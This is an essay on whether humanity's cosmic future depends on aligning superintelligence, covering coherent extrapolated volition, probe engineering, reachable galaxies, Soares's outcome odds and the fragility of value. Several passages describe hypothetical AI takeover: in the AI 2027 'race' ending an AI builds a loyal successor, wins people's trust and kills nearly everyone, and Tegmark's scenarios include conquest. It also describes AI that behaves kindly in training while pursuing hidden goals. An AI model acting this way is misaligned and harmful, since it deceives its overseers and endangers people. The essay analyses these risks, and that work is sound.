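# Whether humanity's cosmic future depends on aligning superintelligence

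## Superintelligence, alignment and the reachable universe

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence, so far hypothetical, that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. If people build one, it could design factories and spacecraft that run without human help, and over the following billions of years it could direct the settlement of many galaxies. Its goals might then determine how the matter in those galaxies is used. Some philosophers and AI researchers think nearly all of the future's value depends on those goals. Others expect humanity to keep a worthwhile share of the universe in any case, or think machines with goals quite different from human ones could also make good use of it.

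Superintelligence raises this question because it could keep planning and building after its makers had lost control of it or died. Earlier technologies did not raise it, because people decided what to do with them. Nuclear weapons, for example, could end a civilization, but they would do nothing with the planet afterwards.

### Three meanings of alignment

Roughly, an AI is aligned if it pursues what people want. But "what people want" is ambiguous, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) illustrates with an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. An assistant that obeys his instructions gives him box A, which leaves him without the diamond, while one that serves his present desires gives him box B, or opens both boxes and lets him look.

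Present desires can be a bad guide too. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred tells himself that he is doing it because Steve hurts other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Helping him would satisfy his present desire, but a later, less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. An assistant that serves what people would want on reflection would therefore refuse.

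For the far future, the useful definition is that an aligned superintelligence pursues what people want or would want on reflection, and a misaligned one pursues something else. Obedience alone is not enough, because an obedient machine takes its goals from whoever gives the orders. This definition clearly risks paternalism. Between humans, Yudkowsky would stop interfering once Fred, a hypothetical person, has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people judge each other's deeper wishes badly and like to meddle. He does not extend this rule to very powerful machines, because he thinks giving Fred a genie that warns him about a deadly wish and then grants it would differ little from shooting him.

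### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal for the reflective kind of alignment is coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown further together. An AI would model human minds, work out how their wishes would develop under those conditions, and act where the results agree. Yudkowsky names three quantities that limit how far the AI should trust a result. "Spread" measures how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. "Muddle" measures self-contradiction, as in someone who wants a banana only as long as he has none. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is today.

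Agreement in this sense differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. In the essay's first scheme, it also takes less agreement among humanity's wiser selves to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer into one. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI leaves the problem open, calls a programmer or shuts down.

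Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating what people would want because he trusts nobody, himself included, to write down the right moral principles at the first attempt. Slavery once seemed normal to the societies that practised it, and some present custom may look as bad to later generations. A fixed list of moral rules would preserve such errors, whereas extrapolation could correct them if it works. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, restates the idea as an alternative to programming in any particular ethical theory, with the system having to discover which goals people would want.

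Yudkowsky intends the procedure as a starting point for finding out what arrangement humanity would prefer, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. He called the essay obsolete when he published it, because he had confused this starting point with a description of a nice place to live. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* applies the word "obsolete" to the whole idea, which goes further than his text.

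The wiki's objections are stronger. One is that such a system would be extremely difficult to build, and Yudkowsky agrees. He thinks ordinary programming is hopeless for the task and that he would have to teach a generally intelligent AI to do it. Another is that human values may not converge. His reply, preserved on LessWrong, is that "coherent" describes the part of the result on which the AI may act, and that elsewhere the AI should keep options open. This makes the procedure safer but not more useful, because it will decide little if people's reflective wishes agree on little. Yudkowsky also admits that somebody has to choose the first definition of volition, and that different satisfactory choices might lead to different final answers. The programmers would then keep some of the influence he wanted to take away from them.

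### Why goals and resources matter

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any aim. A superintelligence could understand human morality in detail and still devote itself to covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces, one of Yudkowsky's examples of training gone wrong.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, most final goals give reasons to gather resources, because matter and energy help with nearly any project. For example, a machine that makes smiley faces and a machine that looks after people could both use the matter and energy of other stars.

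### Self-replicating probes

Reaching those stars, and the galaxies beyond, is partly an engineering problem. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked through a plan for sending machines to every galaxy within range. They wanted to know how many alien civilizations could have reached us by now, but their calculations apply equally to a departure from Earth. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does, and that machines can automate any task. The second assumption is a large one for present technology, but for a superintelligence it nearly follows from the definition.

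Their plan uses self-replicating probes, or von Neumann probes, which land on an asteroid or planet, mine it, and build copies of themselves along with other equipment. They settle on a payload of 30 grams, including the AI. Small things can build much larger ones, just as an acorn of about a gram can grow into an oak. Storage is no obstacle either, since they estimate that a gram of diamond could hold about all the world's data at the time, plus a record of the brain connections of everyone in Britain. Their upper bound is 500 tons, the weight of a far more conservative design from 1980.

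Weight is also the main reason why machines would travel before people. A probe has to carry the fuel with which it brakes at its destination, and the mass of that fuel climbs steeply with speed. If *v* is the speed, *c* the speed of light, *u* the effective exhaust speed of the rocket and *m₁* the payload, then the mass at launch is

*m₀ = m₁ × exp( artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c) )*

To brake from half the speed of light, a nuclear-fission rocket with *u/c* of about 0.04 must start with roughly a million times the mass it delivers. A 30-gram payload thus needs a probe of some 31 tons. A ship with human couples and life support would weigh thousands of tons before any braking fuel, and each thousand tons would require a starting mass of about a billion tons. Better brakes may exist (Armstrong and Sandberg mention magnetic sails), and there are ideas for carrying people in lighter forms, but the handicap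 is severe. The fission figures also depend heavily on engine performance. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 90% of the theoretical maximum, which they call perhaps their least conservative assumption. At 45%, the same probe would have to be about three hundred times heavier.

Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, would fire the probes using solar power, so the probes would not need rockets for departure. Automated mines would take the planet Mercury apart and turn half of it into solar collectors, which would power further mining. This loop would consume the planet in about 31 years. The most energy-intensive launch would send two fusion-powered probes towards each target galaxy at 80% of light speed. It would need six hours of the collectors' output, hence the paper's title. With 500-ton replicators, it would need 11,400 years of output, which is still short compared with journeys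 of billions of years.

### How many galaxies are within reach

Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, anything that leaves now for a sufficiently distant galaxy will never arrive. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years for a signal travelling at the speed of light. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. The reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that a civilization leaving Earth could still reach, is smaller for slower travellers. A ship travelling at a constant fraction of light speed can go only that fraction of the distance. Since volume scales with the cube of distance, a ship at 10% of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light could.

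| Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies reached by coasting probes (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Galaxies reached at constant speed (from Ord's cube rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | 762 million | 10 billion |
| 99% | 4.13 billion | 19 billion |

At half of light speed, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty, mostly because cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting probe. A probe launched at that speed gets about half as far as a ship that re-accelerates during the journey, so it covers about an eighth of the volume. Ord's higher count of galaxies accounts for the rest of the difference. Maintaining speed would require either continuous thrust or repeated stops, and Ord warns that the craft would have to survive for millions of years between groups of galaxies. He expects such journeys to be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood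 humans.

Even at the lowest figure in the table, more than a hundred million galaxies are reachable. A superintelligence could send small probes to them long before crewed ships became practical, and the probes would carry the goals it had at launch. Whether anyone could revise those goals later is a separate question.

The limits depend on cosmology that is less settled than it was in 2021. Ord assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument. Combined with observations of supernovae and the cosmic microwave background, these suggest that dark energy changes over time, although researchers have not yet distinguished new physics from systematic errors. *Does Early Dark Energy Absorb the DESI Late-Time Dynamics Signal?*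 (2026) points out that if the trend is real and continues, the acceleration could weaken and eventually stop. On Ord's analysis, an end to acceleration would remove the finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies. He suspects that usable resources would still be finite, since most matter may have decayed before anyone arrived and other civilizations would claim their own regions.

### The lives this matter could support

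Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people the stars could support. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which has about 10¹³ stars. According to one estimate, a planet-sized computer powered by a single star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. On these figures, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential human lives. Bostrom also gives a figure for biological people, for readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person. At 10¹⁰ people per star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ at any one time.

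His estimate for a wider region, as reported in an EA Forum entry, is 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars, which could sustain about 10³⁵ biological humans or 10⁵⁸ digital minds. By comparison, about 10¹⁶ people would live if humanity stayed on Earth at roughly its present numbers for another billion years.

Waiting for the universe to cool might increase the total amount of digital computation. The minimum energy for erasing a bit of information falls with temperature, and Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the background radiation will be a trillion times colder than today. He treats the resulting trillionfold gain in computation as an upper bound, because hardware may not work reliably in such cold.

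These calculations estimate capacity, and further assumptions are needed to show that using it would be valuable. Bostrom's argument requires that a life matters no less because many others exist, and that its distance in time makes little difference. He also assumes that the lives would be worth living, reasoning that any civilization able to settle the supercluster could provide at least minimally favourable conditions. This assumption depends on alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would have the same ability but might have no reason to use it. It is also uncertain whether a civilization would want as many minds as possible. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, Ćirković adopts a similar aim as a working hypothesis about intelligent communities, but concedes that its validity is highly uncertain.

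Bostrom argues that utilitarians who want the largest total of well-being should put safety ahead of speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting the risk of losing this future by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figures would justify an even longer delay. Each year of waiting puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion, so losing 1% of the reachable volume would take some 50 million years. By these estimates, spending years or even centuries on making a superintelligence safe would sacrifice almost none of that future.

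The calculation changes for someone concerned with people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom argues that, on this view, eventually settling the stars is not enough, because people alive today may die of old age before the benefits arrive. If advanced technology could extend their lives indefinitely, they would have reason to want it soon, but would have to weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

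## How good or bad the long-run outcomes could be

The number of galaxies within reach determines how large the future could be, but how good it could be depends on what fills them. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022) offers a seven-step scale for comparing the possibilities. Soares and Bensinger both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. The views in the essay are Soares's. Bensinger devised much of the scale and asked Soares to put odds on it.

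### Seven steps from utopia to dystopia

| Step | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | The future realizes at least 95% of its potential value. |
| Weak utopia | It falls short by more than 5%, but is at least as good as a reachable universe full of human civilizations whose people lead far safer and more fulfilling lives than today's. |
| Pretty good | It is worse than weak utopia, but at least as good as a reachable universe full of lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022. |
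| Conscious meh | It is worse than "pretty good" and no worse than an empty universe, and it contains a lot of conscious experience. |
| Unconscious meh | It has the same range of value, but contains little or no conscious experience. |
| Weak dystopia | It is worse than an empty universe, but falls short of strong dystopia. |
| Strong dystopia | It is about as bad as physically possible. |

An empty universe is the neutral point. The two "meh" steps cover the same range of value and differ only in whether the universe contains conscious beings. Soares's example of the unconscious kind is a universe full of tiny molecular squiggles, which are some machine's goal.

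The definitions do not mention human survival. A prosperous civilization that never left the solar system would be better than an empty universe but far worse than billions of galaxies of fairly happy people, so it would rank as "meh". This ranking follows if one adds up lives as Bostrom does, but it will look perverse to anyone who cares mainly about the people alive today.

### Soares's odds

Soares considers four cases. In the first, people build a superintelligence and solve every problem involved in aiming it at what they would ideally want. In the second, humans never build advanced AI or greatly enhance their own minds. Soares finds this so unrealistic that he imagines a simulation whose operator keeps stopping them. In the third, a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and uses the reachable universe for its own goals. In the fourth, people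 build and deploy a misaligned superintelligence.

The table gives his odds. The percentage in brackets is each number divided by the sum of its row, and "~0" means a probability below 0.5%.

| Case | Strong utopia | Weak utopia | Pretty good | Conscious meh | Unconscious meh | Weak dystopia | Strong dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned superintelligence | 1 (about 100%) | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
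| Humans without superintelligence | 1 (3%) | 5 (15%) | 7 (21%) | 5 (15%) | 14 (42%) | 1 (3%) | ~0 |
| Aliens with superintelligence | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 40 (43%) | 20 (22%) | 25 (27%) | 5 (5%) | ~0 |
| Misaligned AI | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 1 (10%) | 9 (90%) | ~0 | ~0 |

Soares calls these numbers "off-the-cuff", rough and unstable, and did not base them on a quantitative model. He published them because he thinks readers learn more from them than from words like "unlikely".

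The row for aligned superintelligence follows almost from its definition. If a machine pursues what people would ideally want, and every technical problem is solved, it is very unlikely to waste the future by their standards. A superintelligence that faithfully obeyed one government is a more awkward case. It would probably count as misaligned, but Soares's odds for misaligned AI are for a machine whose goals arose by accident during training. He expects such goals to overlap very little with human ones, and such machines to be conscious only rarely.

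He gives strong dystopia a probability close to zero in all four cases, because it would require something actively trying to make the universe as bad as possible. Still, a probability just under 0.5% is hard to ignore when the outcome is the worst physically possible.

### Working out one row

Soares combines three scenarios in the row for humans without superintelligence. He thinks it four times as likely as not that aliens, or an AI that aliens built, would eventually overpower such a humanity. He gives a weight of 0.2 to humans keeping control, 0.5 to takeover by evolved aliens, and 0.3 to takeover by a misaligned AI that aliens built.

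The odds for aliens and for misaligned AI are those in the table above. For humans who keep control, his odds are 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : ~0, which add up to 73. Strong utopia therefore gets 10 ÷ 73, or 13.7%, and weak utopia 50 ÷ 73, or 68.5%. Multiplying each percentage by its weight and adding the results gives the row, in percentage points:

| Step | Humans keep control (× 0.2) | Aliens take over (× 0.5) | Alien-built AI takes over (× 0.3) | Total, before rounding of the parts |
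|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Weak utopia | 13.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 14.2 |
| Pretty good | 0.5 | 21.7 | 0 | 22.3 |
| Conscious meh | 1.4 | 10.9 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Unconscious meh | 1.4 | 13.6 | 27.0 | 42.0 |
| Weak dystopia | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0 | 3.0 |

Dividing the totals by three and rounding to whole numbers gives 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1, as in Soares's table.

Most of the pessimism in this row comes from outside humanity. Of the 42 percentage points for "unconscious meh", 27 come from the alien-built AI and fewer than two from humans. Soares gives humans an 82% chance of weak utopia or better if they keep control, compared with 18% for the row as a whole. The higher figure is the better one for readers who doubt that aliens will ever arrive.

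Soares nevertheless guesses that permanently giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse than one with a fully aligned superintelligence. The two estimates can both be right, because weak utopia covers a vast range. It runs from just below 95% of the potential value down to a universe of flourishing but merely human civilizations. The steps rank outcomes without measuring the distance between them, and Soares never says what share of the potential value that universe would have. It might be a thousandth if minds far beyond ours could have far better lives.

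### Tegmark's scenarios and "AI 2027"

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible arrangements between people and machines. We can naturally sort them by who is in control and whether humans survive.

| In control | Humans survive | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | *Egalitarian utopia*: people, cyborgs and uploaded minds live together without private property. *Enslaved god*: people confine a superintelligence and use its inventions, for good or ill. *1984*: a surveillance state bans the research that would lead to superintelligence. *Reversion*: people return to a pre-technological way of life. |
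| Humans in part | Yes | *Gatekeeper*: a superintelligence prevents anyone from building another and otherwise interferes as little as it can. *Protector god*: a hidden superintelligence promotes human happiness while people go on feeling in charge. |
| AI | Yes | *Benevolent dictator*: an AI openly runs society under strict rules that most people welcome. *Libertarian utopia*: property rights keep the peace between people and far more capable machines. *Zookeeper*: an AI keeps some humans much as a zoo keeps animals. |
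| AI | No | *Conquerors*: an AI gets rid of humanity as a threat or a waste of resources. *Descendants*: machines gradually replace people, who regard them as worthy heirs. |
| Nobody | No | *Self-destruction*: humanity kills itself by other means before it builds superintelligence. |

Humans survive in nine of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, but a scenario's place in this table is a poor guide to its place on Soares and Bensinger's scale. In Reversion, humans stay alive and in control but leave nearly every reachable star unused, which makes it a "meh" outcome, however pleasant village life might be. Descendants could fall almost anywhere on the scale. If the machines that replace humanity have rich conscious lives, the outcome might be close to utopia, but if they feel nothing, it would probably be "unconscious meh". Tegmark leaves open whether the machines in Conquerors and Descendants are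 conscious.

Views about control also separate the camps in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a survey of expert opinion by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025). Adherents of the "dominance" doctrine think whoever first builds superintelligence will control it, and through it everybody else. Adherents of the "extinction" doctrine expect humanity to lose control, and then to die out or lose its power for good. Adherents of the "replacement" doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without ending civilization or fundamentally reshaping it, and they reject the premise that a superintelligence will soon be able to settle galaxies.

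*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings, which depend on whether a committee of company executives and government officials carries on after learning that its most advanced AI is probably misaligned. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it and wins people's trust. In 2030 the machines kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. Robots then industrialise the solar system and spread beyond it. The AI keeps some bioengineered, human-like creatures whose role is to approve of everything it does.

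In the "slowdown" ending, the committee pauses. Researchers go back to AIs whose reasoning they can read and work up from those to an aligned superintelligence. People grow rich, settle the solar system and prepare to go further.

Both endings reach space and might look much the same from far away, so expansion alone doesn't show that things have gone well. The slowdown ending leaves a small committee in control of the most powerful machines on Earth. That ending would match Soares's row for aligned superintelligence only if the committee, or its successors, wanted roughly what humanity would want on reflection.

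### The gain from alignment

The title question becomes sharper with numbers in place of ranks. Let *V* be the expected value of the future, with an empty universe at 0 and the best attainable future at 1. The gain from alignment is

*gain = V(aligned) − V(misaligned)*

If people do build superintelligence, and *p* is the probability that it is aligned, the expected value of the future is

*p × V(aligned) + (1 − p) × V(misaligned)*

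Each percentage point added to *p* therefore raises the expected value by a hundredth of the gain.

Suppose, for illustration, that *V(aligned)* is 0.9 and *V(misaligned)* is 0.01. The difference is 0.89, so almost all of the future's value depends on alignment, and raising *p* by ten percentage points adds 0.089 to the expected value. Soares's odds imply values close to these, since he considers a strong utopia nearly certain if superintelligence is aligned and expects a wasteland if it is misaligned.

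Now suppose that *V(aligned)* is only 0.3, because people use aligned superintelligence to pursue mediocre goals, and that *V(misaligned)* is 0.25, because machines with strange goals still build a valuable civilization. The gain from alignment drops to 0.05, and the same ten-point increase in *p* adds only 0.005. If alignment has a 50% chance, improving *V(aligned)* from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.05, which is ten times as much. Someone who believed these numbers would be more concerned with what people ask of superintelligence than with whether it is aligned.

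The gain can also exceed 1. If a misaligned superintelligence filled the universe with suffering, *V(misaligned)* would be negative. If *V(misaligned)* were −0.5 and *V(aligned)* were still 0.9, the gain would be 1.4.

Much also depends on how value grows with resources. A misaligned superintelligence might leave humanity one galaxy in a hundred million and do nothing of value with the others. If value rises in proportion to the matter in use, as in Bostrom's sums over possible lives, *V(misaligned)* would then be about one hundred-millionth. If value levels off once everybody has a long and excellent life, that one galaxy might bring *V(misaligned)* close to 1. Two people who agree about what the machines will do could therefore still disagree about how much alignment matters.

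### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers mostly cover how likely good and bad outcomes are. In an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), respondents gave about a one-in-three chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The research group AI Impacts has since run a much larger series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods.

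One of its questions resembles a short version of the seven-step scale. Researchers assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The wording is given in the terms of a Manifold prediction market, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers answered at least some questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

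In answer to a separate question, researchers estimated the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The newest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. Among the 1,489 respondents to three versions of the question combined, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

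The median had been 5% in 2023, so it doubled in little more than a year. Opinion probably changed less than that suggests, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a modest shift can move the median from one to the next. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers also disagree widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%. He put the same question to 241 language models, and their median was also 10%, but he thinks they are probably repeating published human estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence.

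None of these percentages estimates *V(misaligned)*. The question combines extinction with severe disempowerment, although a universe without people could differ greatly in value from one where they survive without power. It also concerns what happens to humanity, so a researcher who expects machines to replace people and build something wonderful would have to report that as a catastrophe.

The sample also has limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. Some people who have worked at these companies are more worried. In SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý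 výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of interviews, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. However, the interviewers approached people through their own contacts and spoke to a disproportionate number of safety researchers.

Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The two findings are compatible, since a person can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about more immediate problems.

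Researchers' answers depend on wording, even when the questions sound almost identical. In the 2024 round, their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the 56-year gap. Researchers have even less experience to draw on when they estimate the chance of extinction, so those answers may be just as sensitive to wording.

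## The view that almost everything is lost without alignment

Soares expects a misaligned superintelligence to leave the universe about as valuable as an empty one. Yudkowsky, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), agrees. Their case has four steps:

1. Human values have many independent parts, so a mind can have some of them and lack the rest.
2. A strong optimizer, meaning a system that searches very widely for whatever best serves its goal, drives the things its goal omits to extreme settings.
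3. The training that produces AI does not select for the whole set of human values.
4. The matter of the reachable universe therefore goes to something that nobody would value.

The first two steps make up the fragility of value, the claim that the future would lose nearly all its worth if the goals shaping it left out a few parts of human values.

*Losing the Future*, part of the book's online supplement, gives the current version of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a region of space ten thousand light years in radius, ten thousand years from now. Machines have enclosed every star to harvest its energy, and nobody is happy about it. The machines might use the energy to make tiny titanium cubes, or to pursue a thousand alien goals at once. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that a feature will exist in the distant future only if something wants it there. People who kept control would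 presumably want happiness and arrange for it, but a machine with other goals would produce happiness only by accident. The argument changes little if the machine spares humanity, because one surviving planet is a minute part of the reachable universe.

### A mind without boredom

Yudkowsky's most famous example, from his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), is a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing again and again. It would fill all the space and time within its reach with repetitions of one superb experience.

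Suppose a mind scores experiences out of 100 by every human standard, such as love, beauty and discovery, except the dislike of repetition. At first it explores, because it may find something better. Eventually it finds an evening that scores 99.9, and anything new would probably score lower. A person would still choose something new, because the same evening is worth less to them each time they repeat it. For this mind the thousandth repeat still scores 99.9, so it stops searching and copies that evening across the galaxies.

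Yudkowsky argues that a mind can succeed without human boredom, even though boredom is useful. In his view, a good planner explores only as long as exploring serves its goals, and then sticks with the best option it has found. In humans, evolution turned this strategy into a craving for novelty that persists even when novelty has no further use. A superintelligence could spend a million years on research because its final goal required it, and then stop seeking anything new.

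It would also be hard to put boredom back in. According to a summary of another Yudkowsky essay, reposted from the LessWrong wiki by MinibearRex (2013), people don't want to get bored of breathing or thinking, but they do want to get bored of replaying the same level of a video game, and changing the shade of a pixel should not make it count as a different game. A machine that valued novelty without sharing this sense of what is new might fill the galaxies with trivial variations on a single experience.

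Yudkowsky describes other damaging omissions. A mind that did not care whether its feelings matched reality might enjoy the feeling of helping a friend without having any friends. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he is not certain this is possible. He claims only that more than one omission would be this damaging, not that every omission would.

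*In Praise of Boredom* gives Yudkowsky's short list of the most important human qualities, which begins with sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He thinks losing any one of these would remove most of the future's expected value. He adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few, humans might even want to be its friends. This makes his thesis more plausible, because a good future would depend on a few deep traits rather than on most details of human taste.

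A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure matters, might rank the repeated evening close to the best possible outcome. *Losing the Future* considers a similar case, in which endless copies of the smallest brain that can feel maximum pleasure fill the galaxies. Yudkowsky and Soares call this an "incomprehensible tragedy" compared with a more varied and complex future. They therefore need readers to agree that pleasure without variety is worth very little, not just somewhat less.

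### What a strong optimizer does to the rest

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make the second step more precise with a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute means less of another. They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. This happens even if the robot has no ill will towards the person, because if an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to further its goal.

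They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose each starts at 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement will raise both to about 7.1. If no attribute can go below zero, diversity and well-being fall to zero. The sum of revenue and engagement rises from 10 to 14.1, while total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

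In this case, omitting half of what people care about reduces total value by 30%, which is far from losing everything. The loss is much larger if the omitted attributes can become very negative, for example if well-being turns into misery. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can then be arbitrarily large, provided that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while total value stays above a fixed level.

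Everything is also lost if the parts multiply instead of adding up. If total value were the product of the four numbers, the balanced state would be worth 625 and the robot's choice zero. Yudkowsky's examples assume something like multiplication. That is easy to accept for consciousness, since a wonderful evening that nobody experiences seems to have no value. It is less obvious for boredom, since the first evening was still good before it was repeated.

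A goal may also include everything people care about but give the parts the wrong weights. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) examines when maximizing a simplified measure, such as test scores in place of education, does harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up Neth's suggestion that such a measure might respond to every attribute and still be too simple. In one of the paper's examples, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but reduce satisfaction. One goal that favours more of both is still best achieved by a plan that gives up satisfaction entirely.

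Their theorem concerns the frontier of what is possible, where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. For every point on this frontier, some goal that includes all the right attributes ranks that point highest. Pursuing the worst such goal therefore leads to an outcome as bad as the worst point on the frontier.

Most errors need not lose so much value. Suppose that people value two attributes as 2*a* + *b*, while the machine values them as *a* + 2*b*, so its relative weights are wrong by a factor of four. If the limit on resources is *a*² + *b*² ≤ 1, the outcome the machine ranks highest still has 80% of the best attainable value by human standards. If the limit is *a* + *b* ≤ 1, the machine puts everything into *b*, and the outcome has 50%. A severe error in the weights can therefore leave most of the value, depending on what trade-offs the physical world allows.

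### What training selects for

Yudkowsky and Soares know of no law by which gradient descent would make a powerful system care or want to preserve happiness. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors. The adjustments depend on how the network behaves in training, and very different final goals might lead to the same behaviour there. A machine could behave kindly because it cared about people, or because kindness currently served some other purpose.

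*Losing the Future* also appeals to the history of AI. In the 2000s, some enthusiasts insisted that the only realistic way to build a thinking machine was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron, but engineers found another way. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that progress in understanding thought has nearly always revealed more ways of building a mind. They conclude that a machine could serve the functions that curiosity or pleasure serves in people without having either.

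They guess that a superintelligence has a "significantly less than" 50% chance of caring about consciousness, and a still lower chance of caring about happy experiences. They would not be shocked if it did care, because pleasure and consciousness might be simple solutions to problems that many minds face. They think it would be much stranger for a machine to acquire a sense of humour.

This part of the case is weaker than the mathematics. No known law would make machines caring, which is a good reason to worry, but this does not show that training will fail. Developers choose what to reward, and they train their systems on enormous amounts of human writing. Experiments on current models give some evidence of how this training turns out, though none of those models is a superintelligence.

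### Whether this is human chauvinism

Soares and Yudkowsky say they do not want a future limited to human tastes, though to some critics the argument sounds like prejudice, as if the galaxies were worthless unless they suited one species. Soares hopes that people will build digital minds with new kinds of desires and joys, and will respect them as much as biological people. He wants humanity to meet aliens who challenge its ideas of what is good, and he hopes his descendants will have values that astonish him. Yudkowsky would be pleased by a civilization of strange beings who trade goods he cannot imagine.

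They argue that this openness is itself a human value. Some humans enjoy variety, sympathize with minds unlike their own and want their morals to improve. Other minds need not share these attitudes. A machine whose goal is to make titanium cubes would have no interest in alien art or in befriending digital people. If humans gave up control for the sake of tolerance, the universe might end up controlled by a mind that tolerates no others.

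Yudkowsky used to hold the opposite view. As a child he read science fiction in which narrow-minded villains enslave aliens and deny that machines can feel, while the heroes embrace every kind of mind. He still shares the heroes' sympathies but no longer believes that all minds would return them. He also argues that changing human morals for the better requires a standard of what is better, and that only human brains contain one.

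A moral realist would dispute the last point. If there are moral facts that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover, a superintelligence might find them without inheriting anything from humanity. Yudkowsky answers with the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a machine might know exactly what is right and still pursue some other goal. To rebut this, the realist has to show that moral knowledge also motivates whoever has it, which is much harder to establish than the existence of moral facts.

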